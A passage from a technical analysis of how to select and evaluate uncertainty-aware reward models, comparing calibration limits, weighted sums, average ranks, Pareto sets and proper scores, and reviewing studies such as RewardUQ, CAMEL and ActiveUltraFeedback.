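Predictors B and C from the earlier examples show how this rule compares with four alternatives. Both have a win rate of 80% and perfect calibration. B gives its favourite 80% on every pair, while C gives 95% on half the pairs and 65% on the other half. Predictor D is C with all rewards and interval limits doubled. It favours the same responses as C, but gives them 99.7% and 77.5%. Its probabilities are too high by 4.7 points on one half and 12.5 on the other, so its ECE is 0.086. (All calculations on these predictors are the author's.)

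The ranking score also requires intervals. Assume that for B and C the two responses' uncertainties, multiplied by β, add up to 1.0 on every pair. Their predictions are then confident if the reward gap exceeds 1.0. B's gap is always 1.39, so all its predictions are confident. C's gaps are 2.94 and 0.62, so its predictions are confident only on the half of pairs with the larger gap. D's gaps and intervals are both twice as large as C's, so its predictions are confident on the same pairs as C's.

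| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.086 |
| EBCE | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Ranking score (α = 0.2) | 0.397 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.1375 | 0.146 |

B's ranking score depends heavily on the assumption about its intervals. If they were wide enough to overlap on every pair, the score would be zero.

The next table shows which predictor each rule selects, from all three and from B and D alone.

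| Rule | Procedure | From B, C and D | From B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits, then ranking | Discard models above either limit, then take the highest ranking score | C | B |
| Weighted sum | Take the highest value of ranking score − k × ECE | C | D if k is below 1.15, B if it is above |
| Average rank | Rank the models on each measure and take the lowest average | C | Tie |
| Pareto set | Keep every model that no other model beats | C | Both |
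| Proper score | Take the lowest Brier score | C | D |

Every rule selects C when it is available, but the rules disagree about whether B or D is better. *RewardUQ*'s rule would choose B because D exceeds the ECE limit. However, a developer can turn D into C, which is better than B, by dividing D's rewards and intervals by 2. No rescaling can improve B.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum needs a weight, k, that sets how much ECE counts relative to the ranking score. With k = 1, a rise of 0.01 in the ranking score offsets a rise of one percentage point in ECE, and D scores higher than B (0.410 to 0.397). With k = 2, B scores higher (0.397 to 0.324). The definitions of the two measures provide no natural value for k, since the ranking score is a difference between two ratios of counts and ECE is an average error in probability.

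Researchers often give every component the same weight. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) scores open-source language models with

CRS = αC + βR + γU

where C, R and U stand for calibration, robustness and uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1. (These α and β are unrelated to *RewardUQ*'s.) It sets each weight to 1/3 and also tries two other weightings, which leave the order of the top and bottom models unchanged.

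Weighting every measure equally can still give one quality more weight than another. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) rank nine image classifiers by eight equally weighted measures. Three measure classification performance and five measure reliability, so reliability gets five-eighths of the total weight. Two of those five are versions of ECE, and two others, the Brier score and log loss, already combine calibration with discrimination.

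Albzour and Lam tested how much the weights mattered by drawing 5,000 random sets of weights. The same ensemble, made of the two top-ranked classifiers, came first in 96.8% of the draws. It also came first when they left out any single measure. But its advantage over the best single classifier was not statistically significant on any measure, so the top choice can stay the same when the weights change even if the differences in performance are small.

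Other comparisons are less stable. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random weightings of six language-model benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of them, and 23 models ranked first at least once. Even with nearly equal weights, the top model changed in 12% of the draws. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights, partly because information carried by two benchmarks is counted twice.

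Many weighted sums first rescale each measure so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. The result then depends on which models are compared. Among B, C and D, B would get 0 for its ranking score and 1 for its ECE, and D the reverse, so they tie at 0.5 with equal weights. If a fourth model with an ECE of 0.30 and a ranking score of 0.45 is added, D's ECE is no longer the worst. D's total rises to 0.86 while B's stays at 0.5, although neither model has changed.

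### Average ranks

Averaging each predictor's ranks on the two metrics avoids the problem of units. Between predictors B and D, D ranks first on ranking score and second on ECE, and B is the reverse, so each has an average rank of 1.5. But ranks discard the size of the differences, so the two would stay tied however much D's ECE exceeded B's.

Adding a model that nobody would choose can break the tie in either direction:

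| Added model | Its ranking score | Its ECE | B's average rank | D's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| F | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2 |

Adding model E, which is worse than D on both measures, moves B down to third place on ranking score. Adding model F, which is worse than B on both measures, moves D down to third on ECE. A developer could therefore change the winner by adding a weak competitor.

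*Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranks language models on history questions from a real benchmark by their average rank for accuracy, time and length. Adding Llama-2 to the comparison reverses the order of two models already in it.

Average ranks are more often used to combine results across datasets than across measures. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) uses them to compare eleven ways of estimating uncertainty on 22 datasets about how the body absorbs and processes drugs. It ranks the methods on each dataset and averages the ranks separately for each measure. An ensemble of networks with dropout had the best average rank on all three main measures. On the benchmark's own performance measures, however, LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, ranked first on more datasets than any other method. Its ranks ranged from first to last, which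 worsened its average. A developer working on one dataset might therefore be better off with LightGBM.

The average ranks also left many differences between methods uncertain. On the Brier score, for example, statistical tests distinguished the leader from only two of the other ten methods. Fredsgaard and colleagues averaged 250 scores for each method on each dataset. When they instead used a single held-out part of the data and one training run, the same method led on the Brier score only 20.4% of the time.

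These tests compare average ranks, so their results can also depend on which other methods are included. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that the difference between two methods can be significant in one pool of competitors but not in another. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts the datasets on which each method wins.

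### Pareto sets

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto set. Predictor C dominates B because it has the same ECE and a higher ranking score. It also dominates D because it has the same ranking score and a lower ECE. Neither B nor D dominates the other, so both would be in the Pareto set if C were removed.

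This rule needs no weights, and if one model dominates another, adding a third cannot change that. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) uses it to compare the efficiency and reliability of methods for estimating uncertainty. The paper's new method dominated both a single network with averaged weights and a method based on repeated sampling, with few exceptions, one of which was ECE on a set of questions about images.

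Chance can keep a worse model in the Pareto set. On a finite test set, B's measured ECE tends to be slightly lower than C's, although both true values are zero. Whenever it is lower, B stays in the Pareto set, even though C is the better predictor. A developer can reduce this problem by treating a difference between models as real only if it is larger than the noise.

A developer who wants a single winner still has to choose from the set. *Socrates Loss* (2026) plots error rate against ECE and recommends the point closest to zero on both. On such a plot, B and C coincide, because they have the same win rate and the same ECE. Using the ranking score instead of the win rate separates them. The distance from the ideal point, with a ranking score of 1 and an ECE of 0, is then

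√((1 − ranking score)² + ECE²)

which gives 0.504 for C, 0.511 for D and 0.603 for B. Squaring the two terms makes the smaller one count for little, so D's ECE of 0.086 adds only 0.007 to its distance. The rule is in effect another way of weighting the measures.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) instead scores each method by the distance between the combinations of coverage, risk and regret it can reach and the best achievable ones. Coverage is the share of cases the method keeps. A score of 0 means that the method reaches the optimum, and 1 corresponds to ordering the cases at random. This works when an evaluator can calculate the optimum, but for ECE and the ranking score on human preferences, the optimum depends on what share of people prefer each option in a pair, which is usually unknown.

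### A single proper score

The Brier score sets the relative weight of calibration and discrimination. D's better discrimination lowers its score by 0.0225 relative to B's, and its miscalibration raises it by 0.009. D therefore has the better (lower) score, 0.146 to B's 0.160. Log loss also ranks D ahead of B, but by a much smaller margin, 0.493 to 0.500.

The Brier score also avoids a fault in the ranking score, which can rise when a model's unconfident predictions get worse. The other four rules have this fault because they use the ranking score. Suppose a version of C loses nearly all its skill on the harder half, but remains calibrated and is still confident only on the easier half. Its ranking score rises from 0.496 to 0.549. Its ECE and EBCE are zero, so it is within both of *RewardUQ*'s limits, and it ranks above the original under all four rules. But its Brier score is worse, at 0.149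 compared with the original's 0.1375.

Researchers have used proper scores to compare uncertainty methods for years. Fredsgaard and colleagues use the Brier score for the 13 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and Heiss and colleagues use log loss to fit and compare groups of classifiers.

A proper score for the preference probability does not measure the quality of the intervals that uncertainty-aware reward models also produce. Two models with the same probabilities therefore get the same score, even if one has better intervals.

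For numerical outcomes, Fredsgaard and colleagues solve this with the interval score, which favours narrow intervals but penalises those that miss the observed value. This would not work for reward intervals, because nobody observes a response's true reward. There is also no useful proper score for ranges of probabilities, as explained earlier in the discussion of confidence bounds. A developer can use a proper score to compare the predictions, but needs separate measures for the bounds.

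### Limits close to the noise

With a limit on ECE, a small difference in measured ECE can decide whether a model wins or is eliminated. On 1,000 independent pairs spread evenly over five confidence bins, a model that is overconfident by 4 points in every bin has a true ECE of 0.04 but fails the 0.05 limit about a quarter of the time. A model that is overconfident by 6 points passes about a fifth of the time (author's calculations). With up to 27 settings to choose from, one that passed by luck can easily have the highest ranking score.

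Bias is also a greater problem for a limit than for a ranking. Berta and colleagues would consider an overestimate harmless for ordering models if all of them share it, but it can still push a good model above the 0.05 limit. Bias can also distort a ranking if the models don't share it, and Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) warn in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that ECE's bias may differ from model to model.

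An evaluator can make the limit less arbitrary by measuring ECE on several resamples of the validation pairs and discarding only models clearly above the limit. Repeating the whole selection on each resample would show how often the winner changes.

### When a limit makes sense

Fredsgaard and colleagues, drawing on earlier work about molecules, distinguish two uses of uncertainty. A good ranking is enough for ordering predictions or rejecting the least reliable ones, but anyone who bases a decision on the numerical value of a probability or an interval needs that value to have a meaningful scale.

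For example, suppose a developer sends a pair to a slower judge whenever the favourite's predicted chance of winning is below 70%. With C, the harder half of the pairs goes to the judge, and 5% of the remaining predictions are wrong. With D, the favourite's predicted chance in the harder half is 77.5%, so every pair stays with the reward model and 20% of the predictions are wrong. C and D have the same ranking score, so the developer can detect the problem only by checking calibration.

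A weighted sum may still favor a poorly calibrated model, since a high enough ranking score can make up for any calibration error. A limit on calibration error prevents this by excluding every model that exceeds it, whatever its ranking score. The limit also applies to each model separately, so adding a competitor cannot change whether a model passes or reverse the order of two models that pass.

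The limit on ECE should then depend on how the probabilities will be used. One way to set it is to use Gopalan and Hu's result that someone who trusts the probabilities loses at most twice the true ECE. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a true ECE of 0.05 guarantees a loss of at most 0.10. A developer who can tolerate a loss of only 0.04 would need a limit of 0.02, which is below the average measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model on 1,000 pairs with ten bins. Enforcing that limit would require a much larger validation set or a measure that corrects for noise.

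### Recalibrating every model first

A developer who can rescale the rewards does not need to eliminate D, because a temperature of 2 turns it back into C and brings its ECE to zero. All five rules then rank D above B.

Ashukha and colleagues recommend the same step for comparing image classifiers. They show that comparing log loss at different, badly chosen temperatures can rank models arbitrarily. In one case, averaging an ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each ImageNet image worsened its log loss before temperature scaling but improved it afterward. They therefore propose always comparing models at their best temperatures.

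The same reversal can affect the choice of training settings. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on satellite images with several learning-rate schedules, which control how fast the parameters change during training. After 50 passes through the data, one schedule had a lower log loss than another before temperature scaling but a higher one after it. In their experiments, reversals were most prominent with noisy labels, which are common in preference data. They recommend applying any planned corrections before choosing a model. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues likewise suggest using the loss after temperature scaling to choose training settings.

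With 1,000 validation pairs, a developer could add this step to *RewardUQ*'s rule as follows:

1. Divide the pairs at random into two halves, keeping both orders of a pair together.
2. Fit a temperature for each model on one half and divide the model's rewards and interval limits by it.
3. Measure ECE and EBCE on the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat with several random divisions and average the results.
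5. Apply the limits, then choose the highest ranking score.

Ashukha and colleagues use this kind of repeated division, with five random splits, to avoid needing a separate validation set. Fitting the temperature adds little error. With 500 pairs, D's fitted temperature would typically be off by about 7%, which would leave it with a true ECE of about 0.01 (author's calculation). The error must be measured on pairs that were not used in the fit. Albzour and Lam describe their calibration results as exploratory because they did not have a fully independent calibration set.

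After recalibration, the limits no longer exclude models just because their rewards are on the wrong scale, but they still exclude models with errors that a single temperature cannot correct.

Heiss and colleagues describe one such error, in which an ensemble overestimates the randomness in the labels and underestimates the uncertainty caused by limited knowledge. Lowering the temperature makes such an ensemble overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and raising it makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar ones. JUCAL corrects this imbalance with a second constant, which scales how much the members' predictions differ.

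*RewardUQ* gives β a similar role but fixes it in advance for each method. A developer could instead try several values for each model, discard those that fail to meet the EBCE limit and keep the remaining value with the highest ranking score.

Other errors differ between kinds of prompt. *Chinese Decision* (2026), which introduces language models that give probabilities for decisions, reports a pooled ECE of only 0.28%, but errors of 1.1–4.0% in every domain. Before temperature scaling, the smallest model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions, but its average confidence on medical questions was right. A single temperature that reduces the overconfidence on general questions makes the model underconfident on medical ones, and the two errors then cancel in bins that contain both kinds of question. The paper recommends reporting ECE for each domain, and fitting separate temperatures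 if the domain is known when the model is in use.

A fitted temperature may also stop working when the data changes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) calls it "highly specific to the current dataset". But a reward model that passes the limits without rescaling could also be miscalibrated on new prompts, because *RewardUQ*'s search selects its settings for their calibration on UltraFeedback. In both cases, the developer needs labelled pairs from the new source to check the calibration.

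## What the scores show about real reward models

*RewardUQ* compared four methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models, using a selection rule that sets limits on calibration error and then applies a ranking score. All four start from an existing language model and give each response a reward and an uncertainty. They differ mainly in how much of the language model they retrain.

### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

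Two of the methods leave the language model unchanged and work on its embedding, a list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt and response. One of them, an ensemble of small heads, feeds the embedding into 20 small networks that each output a reward. The average of these rewards is the response's reward, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty. The networks train on the same pairs from different random starting parameters, and an optional penalty keeps each one close to its own starting point so that they don't become too alike.

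A Bayesian linear head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. It treats the weights as uncertain, with a normal distribution around their best-fitting values. The uncertainty of a response with embedding z is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where the matrix H adds up the directions in which the two embeddings of each training pair differ, plus a small constant. Uncertainty is low if z points in a direction along which many training pairs differed, and high if it points elsewhere.

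This formula can widen the intervals by including uncertainty that is irrelevant to the comparison. If part of the embedding depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both responses, so training pairs provide no information about its weight. That part cancels in the reward gap but still adds to the uncertainty of each response. Applying the formula to the difference between the two embeddings would remove this extra uncertainty (author's derivation).

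The other two methods change the language model itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable parameters to a model's layers and leaves the original parameters fixed. *RewardUQ* trains eight such sets, each with its own linear output, and again uses the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. This takes more computation than the small heads, but each member of the ensemble computes its own embedding.

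The fourth method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model implies a reward for every response:

r = λ × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where λ is a positive constant. To estimate uncertainty, *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the model's last layer, with 20 random choices of which numbers in the embedding to switch off. This produces 20 rewards for each response.

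### The starting model mattered most

*RewardUQ* started from two families of language models. The Qwen3 models are general-purpose, and those tested had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The LoRA ensemble and the dropout method were tested only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require.

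The researchers chose the training settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs. They also trained the models on two other datasets, one from Skywork with about 77,000 pairs and one from the Tulu 3 project with about 273,000. They tested every model on RewardBench.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it among models trained on UltraFeedback, so the paper does not recommend a single method. The Bayesian head's lead is also hard to interpret because its intervals use a smaller β than those of the small heads and the dropout method, and changing β alone can change how many predictions count as confident.

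The choice of starting model had a clearer effect. Models that started from Skywork had consistently higher win rates and more confident correct predictions than those from ordinary Qwen3. The two methods that leave the language model unchanged gained the most, since they depend entirely on its embeddings. When they started from ordinary Qwen3, they scored below the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method.

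*RewardUQ* notes that most earlier studies of uncertainty in reward models started from general-purpose models, and suggests that their results could have been better with models already tuned for the task. Part of this advantage comes from more training data. The Skywork models had already seen about 95 times as many preference pairs as the Tulu 3 dataset contains, and about 420 times as many as UltraFeedback (author's calculation). A developer who must start from a general-purpose model, for instance because no reward model exists for the language or subject, has more reason to use a method that retrains the language model.

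### Why larger models gained less

Ranking scores rose with model size, but the gains shrank as models grew. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in the larger models. In its more detailed results, the rate of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly with model size than the rate of confident correct predictions rose.

This lowers the ranking score because the formula penalizes each confident mistake more as the win rate increases. Suppose, for illustration, that a larger model raises the win rate from 80% to 90% and the share of pairs with a confident correct prediction from 50% to 60%, while confident mistakes stay at 5% of pairs. The larger model makes half as many mistakes, but it is confident in half of its mistakes, compared with a quarter for the smaller model. At α = 0.2, the ranking score rises only from 0.46 to 0.47. At α = 1, it would rise from 0.45 to 0.55. The flattening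 in *RewardUQ*'s results therefore depends partly on its choice of α.

"Overconfidence" here means that the intervals fail to overlap when the model is wrong. The preference probabilities are not necessarily too extreme. In the reliability diagrams for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller models were the ones with slightly overconfident probabilities. They gave most pairs a probability near 50%, but their few more extreme probabilities were somewhat too extreme.

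### Calibration on the test benchmark

On RewardBench, ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where EBCE rose sharply. That model also had a disappointing ranking score. *RewardUQ* suggests that larger models can overfit in this setup.

These figures exceed the limits of 0.05 and 0.01 that the researchers used to choose settings. A model can therefore meet both limits on the UltraFeedback validation pairs and exceed them on RewardBench, which has different prompts, responses and labels. The limits were an even weaker guarantee for models trained on the Skywork and Tulu 3 datasets, because the researchers had chosen the settings using models trained on UltraFeedback.

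*RewardUQ*'s test figures are also higher because it measures ECE separately in RewardBench's four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and then averages the results. Pooling all the pairs would let overconfidence in one category cancel underconfidence in another.

Smaller groups also add noise. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, or about 750 per category on average. In a category of that size, with ten bins and evenly spread confidences, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured ECE of at least 0.025 (author's calculation). An error of that size is too small to explain an ECE near 0.10, but it matters for models close to 0.05.

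Averaging can have the opposite effect on the ranking score, because that score improves when a model is more confident in an easier category. On RewardBench, the calibration figures are therefore stricter than they would be for pooled pairs, while the ranking score can be more favorable than an average of separate category scores.

### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

*RewardUQ* trained its own models, whereas Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of existing reward models from the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They included all those trained with the Bradley-Terry model and excluded two trained by a different method, whose outputs do not imply preference probabilities.

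RewardBench 2 gives four responses to each prompt, one of them correct. Thies and colleagues used the Plackett–Luce model to turn the four rewards into the probability that each response is the best. They pooled all four probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed ECE. They left out the Ties category, where several responses can be correct. The formula in their appendix divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores. This gives the Plackett–Luce probability only if each score is e raised to the reward. Raw rewards wouldn't work because they can be negative.

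An ECE computed this way is not comparable with one for preference pairs. Suppose a reward model always gives its top-scored response an 85% chance of being the best and each of the other three 5%, but the top-scored response is the best only 65% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 20 points. Top-scored responses make up a quarter of the pooled predictions and contribute 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to ECE. Each of the other responses is the best 11.7% of the time instead of 5%, which adds 0.75 × 0.067 = 0.05. The total is 0.10, half of the 0.20 that the same overconfidence would produce on preference pairs (author's calculation).

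The well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. ECE correlated more strongly with the overall leaderboard score than with any category score, but the correlation was imperfect, so some models ranked higher on one measure than on the other. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for Safety and Focus, which tests whether a reward model detects off-topic responses. It was weakest for Math and Precise IF, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions that a program can verify.

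Thies and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because correctness is more gradual in some categories than in others. A response can be somewhat off topic or somewhat unsafe, so confidence can follow its quality. In maths, one small slip makes a response wrong, but a reward model may give a nearly correct solution almost the same reward as a correct one. The researchers also computed one ECE for each model from all the categories together, so a weak correlation with maths could have a simpler explanation, which is that accuracy in maths is less related to performance in the other categories.

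As with preference pairs, a useless model can be perfectly calibrated, here by giving each of the four responses a 25% probability. The correlation is therefore a property of the models developers have submitted and doesn't follow from how ECE is defined.

The correlation could arise largely because reward models are all about equally confident, which would make the more accurate ones less overconfident. In the example above, raising accuracy from 65% to 85% without changing any probability would reduce ECE from 0.10 to zero. A test after temperature scaling would show how much of the correlation remains when each model's confidence matches its own accuracy.

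Given this correlation, a developer who chooses an accurate model from the leaderboard will often get a fairly well-calibrated one too. But the correlation is too weak to replace a direct check of calibration, especially for a model that will judge maths or compliance with exact instructions.

### Whether the scores predict better language models

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still be a poor guide for training. *RewardUQ* does not test for this, arguing that the quality of the uncertainty estimates is easier to judge without the many other factors that affect training. Testing for it requires training language models with different reward models and comparing the results.

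Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* with nine reward models that were popular and highly rated at the time. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and had it write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses. For every prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another from a random place in the ranking, the same place for every reward model, became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train one language model on each of the nine resulting datasets.

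The researchers put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where people see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on them and three unmodified models. The best of the nine scored 1,216 and the worst 1,172. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the best model's response to the worst's about 56% of the time (author's calculation). Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model's 1,178, a difference within the margin of error. One of these four had trained on choices made by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest of the reward models.

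Frick and colleagues then compared these results with various scores they had computed for the reward models beforehand. The best predictor was accuracy on single pairs from a set of 16,038 human votes, with a correlation of about 0.77. Using accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80. Their explanation is that training can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model is weak. An average over categories, like the one in *RewardUQ*'s test, can hide such a weakness.

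With nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95 (author's calculation). Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of measure and category, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to be an overestimate. The study is good evidence that accuracy on real human votes matters, but weak evidence of how much better it is than the next-best measures.

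RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the trained models' results. The researchers had selected nine reward models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, and the remaining differences may have had other causes. The correlation therefore does not show that a high score is harmful, but it is a reason for caution about small differences in *RewardUQ*'s results, which also come from RewardBench.

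### A Brier score for a different event

The human votes in Frick and colleagues' test set compare responses from 20 language models. A reward model's judgements of the same responses produce its own win rates between those models. One of the paper's measures, a Brier score, evaluates how well these win rates, with their uncertainty, predict which of two language models ranks higher according to people. It does not evaluate predicted probabilities that people prefer one response to another.

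Mistakes on single pairs largely average out in such a ranking. Athene-RM-70B, one of the nine reward models, matched human preferences on only 66.6% of single pairs, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, and its Brier score was 0.07. Its Brier score on the single pairs could not be that low. When a predictor favours the wrong response, it assigns the right one a probability of at most 50%, so the squared error is at least 0.25. With 33.4% of predictions wrong, the average must be at least 0.084 (author's derivation).

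The experiment could not have shown a benefit from calibration, because it used the reward models only to rank 16 responses. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten would not have changed any training pair, so the experiment favored measures that ignore the scale of the rewards, such as accuracy.

Frick and colleagues warn that other training methods may make different demands on a reward model. Reinforcement learning usually maximises

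average reward − λ × (distance from the original language model)

and so uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. Even here, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a developer who tunes λ for each reward model corrects for a uniform error of scale without measuring it. An error that affects only some prompts does not cancel in this way. If a reward model's gaps are twice too large on coding questions and correct elsewhere, training gives the coding questions too much weight, whatever the value of λ (author's derivation).

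### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

More recent studies test particular uses of confidence. Xu and colleagues trained a fast preference predictor on 6,766 pairs and sent the pairs on which it had the highest epistemic uncertainty to DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows the combined system's accuracy on two benchmarks. The second, RM-Bench, includes pairs in which the worse answer has the better style.

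| Uncertainty threshold | RewardBench: share sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs | RM-Bench: share sent | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

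Without the judge, the predictor's accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Sending every pair to the judge raised these to 92.3% and 88.1%. On RewardBench, sending only the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of that improvement (author's calculation).

The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the method's advantage. But the method was still more accurate for the same running time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%, while sending it a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

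If the developer decides what share of pairs to send to the judge, the uncertainties only need to be in the right order. Any transformation that preserves that order would select the same pairs. A fixed threshold is less reliable, because the share of pairs sent then depends on the data. When Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model, a threshold of 1.30 sent only 9.0% of pairs to the judge, compared with more than 40% on the two benchmarks. A developer with a limited budget would have to set the threshold using data from the intended use.

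Calibrated preference probabilities would not solve this problem, since the threshold applies to a separate number that measures distance from the training data.

The next step of their method does use the size of the predictions. To train the language model, Xu and colleagues average the reward gaps between each response and the others to the same prompt. Some gaps come from the fast predictor and others from the judge, which only picks the better response or declares a tie. They turn a verdict into a gap by assigning the better response a probability close to 100%. A probability of 99%, for example, would give a gap of 4.6. A typical gap of 1.0 from the predictor would then count for less than a quarter as much as a verdict, but if the predictor doubled the size of its gaps, that gap would be 2.0 and count for almost half as much (author's calculation). Calibration therefore affects each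 source's influence.

The gains in the trained language models were small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the model trained without DeepSeek-R1 had a win rate of 28.1%. Sending DeepSeek-R1 18.3% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5%. On the MT-Bench benchmark, one of the models trained with random selection tied for the best result. The evidence that uncertainty helps find mistakes is stronger than the evidence that using it this way produces a better language model.

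### Reasoning further when confidence is low

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, use one model as both the fast predictor and the slower judge. The model, built on Qwen3-14B, reads a prompt with two responses and answers A or B. Its confidence is the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two answers:

confidence = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

Confidence is the absolute log-odds, so it plays the same role as the size of the reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model. If confidence is at least 5, the model keeps its first answer. Otherwise it writes a comparison of the two responses before giving a final answer.

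During training, the model earns a reward of +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Each training pair appears twice, once with A and once with B filled in as the first answer. One of these first answers is always wrong, so the model cannot succeed by always repeating the first answer.

| When the model reasons further | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
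| Never | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| When confidence is below 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

The paper's abstract highlights 82.9%, the score for the version that always reasons further. Using confidence to choose which pairs to reason further about gives 81.1%, which is about 70% of the improvement. Reasoning further on a random 70% or so of the pairs would give the same average gain, so the confidence signal is valuable to the extent that it selects fewer pairs than that (author's calculation). Zhu and colleagues report that at this threshold the model is more accurate than two larger models that always reason, and writes far fewer words.

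The threshold makes more sense as a point on an arbitrary scale than as a calibrated probability. A confidence of 5 corresponds to a probability of σ(5) = 99.3% (author's calculation), so the model reconsiders answers that it rates at 99%. If that figure were right, reconsidering could correct at most one such answer in a hundred. A developer chooses the threshold by testing several values and comparing accuracy with the amount of text the model writes.

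The method therefore only needs confidence to rank the pairs correctly. Zhu and colleagues show that accuracy rises steadily with confidence on all three of their training datasets, which is enough to find the pairs most likely to benefit. Halving every confidence and lowering the threshold to 2.5 would select the same pairs.

The scale matters if the model changes but the threshold does not. Zhu and colleagues found that their training lowered the model's confidence overall. A threshold set before training would then select more pairs, even if the order of the pairs stayed the same. A rule based on calibrated probabilities, such as "reconsider any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right", would keep its meaning if the new model were recalibrated.

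Unlike Xu and colleagues' measure, this confidence does not distinguish disagreement among people from a lack of knowledge. It can be low both for a pair of equally good poems and for a pair of difficult proofs, but further reasoning can settle only the comparison of proofs. This probably matters little on benchmarks where most pairs have a better answer that reasoning can identify. It would matter more on ordinary chatbot conversations, where many close comparisons depend on taste.

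### Choosing which pairs to label

*RewardUQ* says that good uncertainty estimates can help in choosing which pairs to label. The natural rule is to label the pairs the model is most uncertain about. Melikidze and colleagues tested that rule against several others in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they had responses from 30 language models, and each rule picked two responses to label as a preference pair. They estimated the rewards and intervals with an ensemble of small heads, the same kind of model as in *RewardUQ*, and retrained it as new labels came in.

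The researchers then used each finished dataset to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's figure is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's is for RewardBench 2.

| How the rule picks two responses | Responses to judge per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
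|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest range for the preference probability (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Highest upper bound on that probability (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Highest and lowest of randomly drawn plausible rewards (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Best and worst after judging all of them | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always the Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

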